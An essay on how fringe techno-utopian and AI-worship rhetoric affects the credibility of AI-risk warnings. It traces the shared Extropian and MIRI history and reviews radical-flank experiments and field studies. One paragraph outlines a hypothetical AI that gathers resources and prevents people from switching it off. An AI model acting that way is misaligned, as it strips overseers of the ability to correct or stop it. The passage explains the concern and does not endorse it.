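# How Fringe Techno-Utopian Rhetoric Affects the Credibility of AI Risk Concerns

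## The rhetoric, the warnings and their common origin

Techno-utopian rhetoric presents technology as the means to a perfected or transcendent human condition. Speakers who apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to end disease and death, merge with human minds, or become humanity's rightful successors. Other people warn that the same machines could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The two camps share a history and a vocabulary, above all the word "superintelligence", which means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. A newspaper reader who first meets that word in a story about a church of AI may later find the warnings hard to take seriously. The same reader may instead find the people who warn sober by comparison, or may never connect the two. How audiences react is a separate question from whether the warnings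 are right.

### What the enthusiasts say

The enthusiasts, meaning people who welcome superintelligence in utopian or religious terms, vary in what they expect. They roughly share what Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, calls the techno-utopian dream, the promise that technology will fix a broken world, the death of the body and the mind's dependence on flesh. Some enthusiasts are also millenarian, meaning they expect an imminent, total transformation of the world, as some religious movements do. Scholars of religion sometimes reserve that word for a transformation that comes through upheaval and use "millennialism" for a peaceful one, and talk about AI includes both kinds.

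The best-known enthusiast is probably Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist and author who has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with their technology. He uses the term "singularity" for the point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), a report for the Associated Press, quotes his forecast that by 2045 we will have "multiplied our own intelligence a millionfold". Kurzweil eventually answered yes when asked whether AI was his religion.

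In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society. The term means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, also calls for speed. Its founders justify this by arguing that thermodynamics favours ever more intelligent systems that use ever more energy, and that people should help the process along.

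Others believe that AI should succeed humanity. In an interview that Qureshi wrote up for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the journalist Jasmine Sun recalled a man who worried less about what would become of humans than about the chance that "the monkeys", meaning humans, "are still running the show". Sun does not think the view is common inside AI companies, but she thinks it makes it "very hard to move forward policy action". Her claim that enthusiasts damage the case for caution is direct, but it rests on one reporter's impression of one community. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the other side when he told Axios (2026) that "people should run the future, not AI". In the same interview he rejected both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", a mostly dismissive word for the belief that AI is likely to end in catastrophe.

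A few groups have gone as far as worshipping AI. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving-car engineer, founded a church named Way of the Future in 2015. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) cites documents that dedicate it to the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He dissolved it at the end of 2020 and gave away its funds of about $170,000, a sum that had not changed since 2017. He revived it in 2023, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) relayed a report that it had drawn a "couple thousand people". Theta Noir began in 2020 as a music and performance project. Its members hold rituals for an imagined AI called MENA, which they expect to abolish inequality, but they also describe the project as performance art, so an outsider cannot easily tell how literally they mean it. *Anden i maskinen* (2026), an article in the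 Swedish magazine Fokus, lists both groups and the Church of Molt as new movements that worship AI as a god.

These groups are tiny and would hardly be worth studying on their own, but people who build AI sometimes talk in a similar way. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) repeats an OpenAI researcher's remark, taken from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, about developers who "believe that building AGI will cause a rapture". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) Fauria notes that Altman once called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky".

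### Robert Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, noticed this way of speaking in the early 2000s in popular-science books about robotics and AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers felt alienated in the world as it was, longed for God to establish a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies because their present ones were not fit to live there.

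Geraci found each element again in the books. The writers he studied resent the limits of bodily life. They look forward to a virtual world shared by intelligent machines and people who have left their bodies by downloading their consciousness into machines. A downloaded mind would think better than before, and it need never die because it could be copied without limit. Geraci describes these beliefs without taking a position on whether the forecasts will come true.

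The word "apocalyptic" is easy to misunderstand. It comes from the Greek for "revelation", and ancient apocalypses encouraged people in hard times. "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative", the scholar Domenico Agostini told Fauria. Geraci's term therefore fits people who promise a paradise, but a modern reader associates it with disaster and is likely to think of the people who warn about AI.

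Thelot extends the comparison to the warnings, using a six-stage sequence: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials are job losses and social upheaval, and the technologist who works out how to control superintelligence replaces the divine rescuer. Kurzweil's books describe the beginning and end of this sequence. Someone who only warns describes the middle and promises no paradise, so the sequence fits the warnings less closely than Thelot suggests. Thelot still concludes from the comparison that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy".

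*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) described the belief that computers would become transcendently intelligent and that people would upload their minds as "ubiquitous in public discussions of robotics and artificial intelligence". Fifteen years later, Geraci told Fauria that the language had hardly changed and that its spread surprised him. He attributed the spread partly to money, since nobody earned much from the fantasy twenty years ago, whereas Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close.

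### The warning

The case for worrying about AI does not depend on mind uploading, paradise or a date for the singularity. Companies are building systems that do a growing share of human mental work, and several openly aim to build systems that do all of it better than people. Developers train these systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and the methods for aligning them, or making them pursue what developers intend, are imperfect. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make more. If such a system also outmatched the people who would have to stop it, they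 could lose control permanently.

People who accept this outline still disagree widely about how likely each step is. AI safety is also broader than the outline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a simple account in which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI belongs to the field, and they argue that this account fits poorly with the way many researchers in the field talk.

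The most prominent person to give the warning is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. He left Google in 2023 and began to speak publicly about the danger. He told Fauria that he wanted the public to put pressure on politicians. That year Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, helped to organise an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems, which more than 33,000 people signed. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

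The people who warn about AI do not all want the same remedy. Tegmark thinks that with regulation AI could help cure diseases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants the world to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Those who warn also sometimes use the enthusiasts' vocabulary, as when Hinton said of the technology, "It really is godlike."

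### From the Extropians to MIRI

The organisation that now asks the world to stop building superintelligence was founded to speed up its development, and its history is the clearest link between techno-utopians and those who warn about AI risk.

The rhetoric and the warnings share an idea that is older than either. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) follows the idea from Good to the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Some people soon took this as good news and others as bad news.

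Many of the people behind the rhetoric and the warnings met on one email list, run by the Extropy Institute. Two transhumanists, Max More and Tom Morrow, founded the institute in California in 1992. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and the institute's principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". Members of the list now hold very different views. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Kurzweil as a notable member, along with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became two of the best-known voices on AI risk. Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the Extropians*, went through the archive and was surprised by how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk the members had already had in the 1990s.

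Some early transhumanists also worried about how the movement looked. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom writes that one aim was to develop an academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings.

Yudkowsky posted a document called "The Plan to Singularity" to the list on 1 January 2000. On 27 July he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The mission in its early tax filings, reproduced in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two descriptions are compatible if the founders thought of friendliness as one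 more thing to build along the way, though the second sounds more careful.

Yudkowsky's later account suggests that he did. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that even after he had accepted friendliness as a consideration, he did not emotionally believe that failure was possible. "I once thought that the Future was indestructible", he wrote. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them, and decided that he had to stop. He wrote this memoir six years after the event, and it may make the change look more sudden than it was. MIRI dates the change to the whole period from 2000 to 2003.

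The institute kept its ties to the enthusiasts after the turn. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped start. Thiel also matched donations to the institute up to $100,000 and joined its board of advisors. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field in those years as "closely tied to transhumanism" and dates the separation to the decade after 2013. LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, gave rise to Roko's basilisk, a near-religious thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who failed to help create it. In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein describes it as larger and more influential than Way of the Future.

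In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and agreed to change its own name. The announcement, MIRI (2013), attributes the change to confusion between the two brands. It also mentions market research in which researchers, in particular, said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad to be rid of a name that gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

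In January 2026, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) covered an online debate in which Yudkowsky argued against Max More and two other old acquaintances from the list. Some critics say that enthusiasts and worriers share one ideology. The history supports a common origin for the older part of the movement, but this account fits Hinton poorly, since he came to the warning through a career in neural networks.

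### Fringe to whom, credible to whom

A fringe view is one that is far from what some audience accepts. It may or may not be true, and it can become more or less accepted without changing. In an example from Bostrom's history, Eric Drexler wrote the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing in 1986. Nanotechnology then became a large business, and its mainstream researchers took care to distance themselves from him. In AI, fringe views have instead become more accepted, if Geraci is right that the very weird is now everywhere.

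Different audiences also disagree about what counts as fringe. Tegmark told Fauria that the race some companies are running is "quite fringe", a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", though those companies are at the centre of the industry when measured by money. Many people would have called Tegmark's own warning fringe not long ago.

"Credibility" covers three things that researchers have to measure separately: whether people believe the claim, whether they trust the speaker, and whether they are willing to act on the claim or be publicly associated with it. The awkwardness that MIRI's market research found concerns the third. A researcher might have found the institute's arguments convincing and still not have wanted "Singularity" on a business card. The name also didn't keep the arguments out of mainstream academic writing. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: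 A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009, during the Summit years, and was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

It also matters whose belief or trust is in question. Scientists can check the argument themselves, but they risk their reputation among colleagues if they endorse it. Policymakers, the audience Sun was worried about, mostly cannot check it and have to consider who else they would be associated with. Journalists choose which speakers the public hears, and a church of AI is an easier story to sell than an alignment method. Members of the public risk less by agreeing openly, so a poll in which most people call AI dangerous does not show whether any senator will risk a speech about extinction.

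## How an extreme group changes opinion of a moderate one

Psychologists call the effect contrast when a church of AI makes Geoffrey Hinton look sober by comparison, and assimilation when readers see him as similar to the church. Experiments have produced both effects, even within a single experiment, so it helps to know what determines which one occurs.

### Contrast and assimilation

*Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) explains both effects with one model. To judge something, a person needs a mental picture of it and a mental picture of some standard to compare it with. People build both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily, and they stop searching once they feel sure enough to answer. Something they have just read therefore has an outsized influence. If they include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, their opinion of that thing moves towards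 it (assimilation), but if they include it in the standard, their opinion moves away from it (contrast).

An earlier experiment by the same two researchers shows the difference. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, Bless and Schwarz (1991) tested 32 students in Mannheim who had no party preference. Some were first asked to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. All the students then rated how trustworthy politicians were, from 1 to 11. When the first question was about politicians in general, students who had just thought about the scandal averaged 3.4 and the others 5.0. When it was about three particular politicians who had played no part in the scandal, thinking about the scandal raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6.

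The explanation is that people include a disgraced politician when they judge politicians in general, which lowers their opinion of the group. When they judge another individual politician, they can only use the disgraced one as a standard of comparison, and a very low one, so the other politician looks better. The experiment had only eight students in each group. The P value for the rise, meaning the probability of a difference at least that large if the scandal had no effect, was below 0.08, while researchers usually want it below 0.05. The experiment therefore illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it.

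The students also answered the two questions in different orders, and their first answer carried over to the second. Those who thought about the scandal and then rated the three individuals before rating politicians in general gave politicians in general 5.5, compared with 4.1 among students who had not thought about the scandal. The same scandal could therefore lower or raise trust in the whole profession, depending on which question came first. Similarly, a pollster who mentions a church of AI could get different answers about "people who worry about superintelligence" depending on whether the pollster asks about Hinton first.

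Small cues can determine whether people group two things together, since the connection is often less obvious than it is with politicians. In one experiment that Schwarz and Bless review, new university students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years and then rated their present lives. Good memories made them more satisfied and bad ones less. When the researchers added the words "that is, before you came to the university", the effect reversed, because the students now treated the event as part of an earlier period and compared the present with it. In another experiment, people rated television in general after picking bad programmes from a list. Their opinion of television fell if the instructions asked for typically bad programmes and rose if they asked for atypically bad ones, although everybody had seen the same list. Similarly, a journalist who presents a church of AI as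 typical of Silicon Valley, or as an oddity, cues readers to group the two together or keep them separate.

People are more likely to group two things together when they share features. Even sharing a birthday with another person moved participants' opinions of themselves towards that person. A very extreme example has the opposite effect, because it has too little in common with the thing being judged and more easily becomes a standard for comparison. Timing also matters. People who saw photographs of faces one after another rated a face as more attractive if the others were less attractive, but when they saw two faces side by side, the less attractive one lowered their rating of the other.

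These cues conflict in the case of AI. Enthusiasts and people who warn about AI both use the word "superintelligence" and share some history, which should favour assimilation. But worshipping a machine is different enough from signing an open letter that it should favour contrast. The model also implies that either effect will be weaker among people who know more, because a striking example is only one of many they can draw on. Survey researchers saw something similar during an election campaign, when earlier questions influenced later answers less as voting day approached.

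### The radical flank

Scholars of social movements have also studied this problem. In 1975 Jo Freeman, writing about the women's liberation movement, used the term "radical flank" for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined "radical flank effect", and in 1984 he reported that moderate black organisations in the United States had received more money as radical ones emerged.

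A radical flank is the part of a movement whose aims or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest. The radical flank effect is the change it causes in support for the movement's moderates. Some scholars expect support to rise through contrast, because the moderates look reasonable beside the radicals. Others expect it to fall through assimilation, or guilt by association, because the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

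It is hard to tell from historical cases alone whether a radical group helps or hurts a moderate one. If moderates gain support while radicals are active, the radicals may have caused the gain, or they may have turned to sabotage to get attention because the moderates were already winning. Moderates may also respond to an unpopular radical group by adopting more popular demands, which could then explain their success. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which group each person reads about.

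### The experiments of Simpson, Willer and Feinberg

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) were the first to do this for radical flanks, in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about and rated one activist group, then a second. The first group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics, giving four combinations. The second group was moderate and was described the same way to everyone.

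The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants and varied the first group's goals and tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and lower meat consumption, or for people to stop eating and using animal products. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, demonstrated outside farms and company headquarters with songs, chants and speeches.

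The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. This time the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group that followed, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and explained the science.

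Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates in both experiments. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on the seven-point scale of the animal rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on the 100-point scale of the climate experiment. The two increases can be compared by dividing each by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely participants' answers varied. The standard deviation was about 1.70 in the animal rights experiment and about 27.8 in the climate experiment, so both increases were about 0.14 standard deviations.

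That is a small effect. If answers followed a bell curve, a random participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than one who had not about 54 times out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. But the results of the two experiments were very similar, even though they concerned different movements. Participants in the climate experiment also became more willing to attend an event or sign a petition for the moderates (from 48.88 to 53.13). The effect did not depend on whether people were Democrats, Republicans or independents.

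The agenda mattered much less. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates (P = 0.717), though it made participants identify with them more. In the climate experiment, it had no significant effect on support for the moderates (P = 0.707) or on anything else the researchers measured about them. The averages for all four combinations were as follows.

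| First group | Support for the moderates, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for the moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to a contrast effect that works in steps. After reading about people who threw stones, participants saw the moderates' tactics as less radical (14.94 instead of 19.14 on the climate scale). People like to think of themselves as reasonable, so participants identified more with a group that now looked reasonable, and people tend to support groups they identify with. The data fit this sequence. Participants in the climate experiment also thought other people approved more of the moderates, which may have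 been a second reason to support them.

Radical tactics had little effect on participants' views on climate policy or their plans to eat less meat. The moderates gained supporters who were more willing to act with them, but the experiments showed no sign that anyone found the moderates' claims more convincing.

The extreme group lost support while the moderates gained it. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the extreme group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical agenda reduced its support by even more, from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical tactics and a radical agenda each reduced support for the extreme group in the climate experiment too.

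The researchers name two main limits. First, participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably favours contrast. If weeks had passed between the descriptions, participants might have remembered only a vague impression of angry activists and applied it to the second group. Second, the researchers assigned tactics and agendas at random, but they only measured how radical the moderates seemed and how far participants identified with them, so they can't rule out that some people identified with the moderates because they already supported them, rather than the other way round.

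The results also hint at assimilation. Once the researchers accounted for how much participants thought others approved of the moderates, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates in the climate experiment was negative. Some of the bad impression of the radicals apparently did carry over to the moderates, but contrast outweighed it. The comparison is also narrower than the phrase "presence of a radical flank" suggests, because participants always read about the moderate group alongside either a radical group or another moderate one, never alone.

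### Later tests of the effect

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments, run in 2021 before Simpson and colleagues published. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. The radicals differed from the moderates only in their tactics, not in their demands. In the British experiment, about sustainable food at a university, pairing the peaceful group with a violent one raised support for the peaceful group by 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found. In the American experiment, about fracking, the gain was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant, though people who already sympathised with the environmental cause did support the moderates more. The main result of the American experiment was that the radicals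 lost support when paired with a peaceful group.

Dasch and colleagues interpret both experiments as evidence of contrast, but British participants rated the peaceful group as slightly *more* extreme when the other group was violent, and American participants saw no difference. If the moderates gained support in Britain without seeming any milder, the sequence that Simpson and colleagues proposed cannot fully explain why. Participants may have wanted to reward the group that behaved well.

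The large British effect has not replicated so far. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the relevant part of that experiment with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The sample was too small to detect an effect of 0.14, so the result is only weak evidence against Simpson and colleagues' finding, but it is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.50.

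A much larger French experiment casts doubt on Simpson and colleagues' finding that extreme tactics can increase support for moderate groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered survey of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The survey found no evidence that extreme tactics increased support for a more moderate climate group, though it should have been large enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. The benefit to moderates may therefore depend on the country, the groups or the wording. Extreme tactics also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions reduced it more. Simpson and colleagues had found no such damage to the cause.

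Outside the laboratory, a long time can pass between one impression and the next. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied two German groups using 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads and committed acts of vandalism. The researchers used a language model to classify attitudes to Fridays for Future and checked the classifications against human ratings. They then tested whether these attitudes were warmer or cooler when the coverage was about Last Generation than when it was about Fridays for Future itself.

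Over 30-day periods, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with warmer attitudes to Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but with cooler attitudes in comments on right-leaning sites. Most of these associations disappeared when the researchers looked at coverage accumulated over the years, and the one in left-leaning comments became negative. The study is observational, and people who comment on news sites are not typical readers. But its results suggest that the effect of contrast can fade, as Simpson and colleagues suspected, and that hostile readers may lump together groups that friendly readers distinguish.

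Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, which summarises a 2025 review of the field by Chamberlain and Madsen, is somewhat more favourable. Many studies find that moderates benefit, though harm becomes more likely when the radicals use violence. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Simpson and colleagues, where moderates gained from a radical group that threw stones. Extreme tactics probably can help a moderate group a little, at least for a short time and among people who can tell the groups apart, but it would be unwise for any movement to count on this.

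### When only the words are extreme

Most AI enthusiasts have extreme expectations but act in mostly ordinary ways. They write books and manifestos, invest money, give interviews and occasionally hold rituals. The research on radical agendas therefore fits them better than the research on radical tactics such as stone-throwing.

The closest comparison is between the first two rows of the table, where the first group was peaceful and only its demands varied. Support for the moderates was higher when the first group's agenda was radical, by about 0.13 standard deviations in the animal rights experiment and 0.06 in the climate one. If the researchers assigned about equal numbers to each combination, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Across all of the first group's tactics, the effect of a radical agenda was only about 0.02 standard deviations in each experiment. These results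 give little reason to expect that extreme talk either makes moderates look better or discredits them by association. A sizable harmful effect should have lowered support for the moderates, and support was no lower.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the general public gives more weight to what a group does than to what it says, since a group can word its mission statement to make a good impression. This is plausible, but the result may also reflect the fact that the radical and moderate tactics differed more than the radical and moderate agendas did. On the climate scale, participants rated the radical tactics about 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the radical agenda only about 26 points more radical than the moderate one. A more extreme agenda might have had more effect. Ending all fossil fuel use within a year is a drastic demand, but it is still a policy, and it is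 less strange than expecting AI to become a god.

Participants clearly noticed the radical agenda and disliked it. In the animal rights experiment, it reduced support for the group that held it about twice as much as radical tactics did, yet it barely changed support for the moderates. People can therefore reject a group for its ideas without changing their opinion of a more moderate one.

People who talk about shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public regards as acceptable, hope that an extreme proposal will make a milder one look centrist. That effect was missing here, although some survey experiments on policy proposals support it. In those experiments, the extreme and mild proposals address the same political question and lie on one left-right scale. It is unclear whether anyone would compare a promise of immortality with a safety regulation, since the first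 is not an extreme version of the second.

The experiments also gave participants more information than most readers have. Each group had its own name and a description of what it wanted and did, so participants had little need to guess. Someone who comes across a church of AI in the news may learn only what its members believe. Simpson and colleagues point out that people who lack information about one group may fill the gap with what they know of another. A reader could assume that the church behaves like a cult they have heard of, or that scientists who talk about superintelligence share its beliefs.

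## Evidence from the civil rights, environmental and anti-nuclear movements

Real campaigns last for years, and the public learns about their radicals and moderates from newspapers, neighbours and opponents rather than from a researcher's description. Field studies can show whether the small effects found in experiments also appear in real campaigns, and they can measure outcomes that an online experiment can't, such as donations and votes. But researchers can't randomly assign radical flanks to movements, so each study needs another way to separate the radicals' influence from other causes.

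### Donations to civil rights groups

Herbert Haines tested for the radical flank effect in the American civil rights movement using the income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. He counted only outside income, such as gifts from individuals, churches, unions and foundations. He ranked the organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) were the most moderate. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference came fifth, followed by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). If militants had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement, as many people believed, the moderates' outside income should have fallen as the militants became prominent.

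The moderate civil rights groups' income generally grew from 1957 onwards. The movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s, while that of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more eager to support the moderates. He saw a similar effect in legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met old demands of the moderate groups.

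Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, pointed out that Haines had estimated or lacked 46% of the income figures. King's organisation and CORE refused to disclose their full accounts. This weakens Haines's main claim less than it might seem, because the claim concerns moderate groups such as the NAACP, for which he had thorough records. Morgan also wondered why the seven groups Haines studied did not include the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, since Haines argued that their growing appeal had made the moderates more acceptable.

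It is harder to say why the moderates' income rose. The rise began three years before students founded SNCC in 1960, although King's organisation dates from 1957 and may have seemed radical enough to some donors. Later in the decade, at least one large donor, the Ford Foundation, had its own reasons to give. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans grew from 2.5% of the foundation's domestic programme spending to 40% between 1965 and 1970. The change coincided with new leadership, and staff were also pushing for it. Another Rockefeller Archive Center article describes the foundation's preference for established organisations working in education and law. A moderate group could have benefited from that preference even if nobody at the foundation had compared it with SNCC. The new leaders may also have acted because of the unrest, in which case the radicals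 did help, but income totals cannot show whether this happened. Waging Nonviolence (2022) goes too far in citing Haines as evidence that the theory is "fairly well demonstrated in history".

The dates weaken the argument from legislation. Morgan's summary lists the Black Panthers among the groups whose actual or threatened violence led to the new laws, but Huey Newton and Bobby Seale did not found the group until October 1966. The Voting Rights Act became law on 6 August 1965, a few days before the Watts uprising in Los Angeles and well before most of the decade's riots.

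### Votes and headlines in the 1960s

Voters seem to have reacted differently from donors. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared county votes in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections with nearby Black-led protests. Wasow used the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for civil rights, because the Democrats were by then the party of that cause. He treated a county as exposed if a protest of some size had happened within 100 miles in the two years before the election, since local news would probably have covered it. In counties that were at least 90% white, nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

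Wasow found a likely reason in public discussion. Civil rights came up more on front pages and in Congress after nonviolent protests, and riots came up more after violent ones. He also analysed 3,213 newspaper articles about 500 randomly chosen protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles on nonviolent protests, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles on violent ones. Articles on nonviolent protests often mentioned a "store" as the target of a boycott or sit-in, while about three quarters of the articles on violent protests that mentioned a store also mentioned a riot. Coverage depended more on the protesters' behaviour than on that of the police. When police attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers still wrote mainly about rights.

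Violence shifted public attention from civil rights to crime and riots, a different harm from making people reject the movement's original claim. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41% named problems such as crime and riots.

Violence may have broken out in places that were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the violence. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests followed that month, about 95% of them within a week. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April should not otherwise affect how a county votes in November. Wasow therefore used rainfall to predict where violence was likely, then tested whether counties where it was more likely voted differently. By this method, he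 estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. As a check, he repeated the analysis with rain from earlier and later in April, when there was little violence for it to prevent, and found no relationship with the vote.

This is the strongest causal evidence from the field studies, though the size of the effect is uncertain. When Wasow compared exposed and unexposed counties without using rainfall, he found a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties are not fully independent evidence. Wasow assumed an effect of about two points when he simulated the 1968 election without the April violence. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who narrowly lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

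Haines and Wasow can both be right. Donors are a small group who already care about a cause, and militants may make them want to strengthen its moderates, while many other people vote for whoever promises order. Wasow also did not ask what voters thought of the NAACP. His results show that violence hurt the political coalition behind civil rights, but the moderate organisations within it may still have gained members and money.

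It is also unclear how far his results apply elsewhere. They come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and Wasow accepts that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warned that racial politics has changed since then and that the destruction of the 1960s "dwarfed" that of recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues had found that a riot in Los Angeles made voters there more liberal on some education measures.

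### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The most direct field test of the radical flank effect comes from Britain. Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing its gantries. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 adults on 4 November and 1,415 of them again from 14 November. The study tested whether the protests changed opinion of Friends of the Earth, a larger and more moderate environmental group. Ostarek and colleagues, including the Simpson who had led the laboratory experiments on radical flanks, published it in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

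Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the two surveys. Many things could have caused that, so the researchers also looked at whose views had changed. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (P = 0.007) and to identify with it more (P = 0.004).

The link between awareness and support was weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 more points of support on the survey's scale. Awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points, which would explain a rise in support of only about 0.02 points even if the whole link were causal. Support rose by an average of 0.06 points, so about two thirds of the rise probably had another source.

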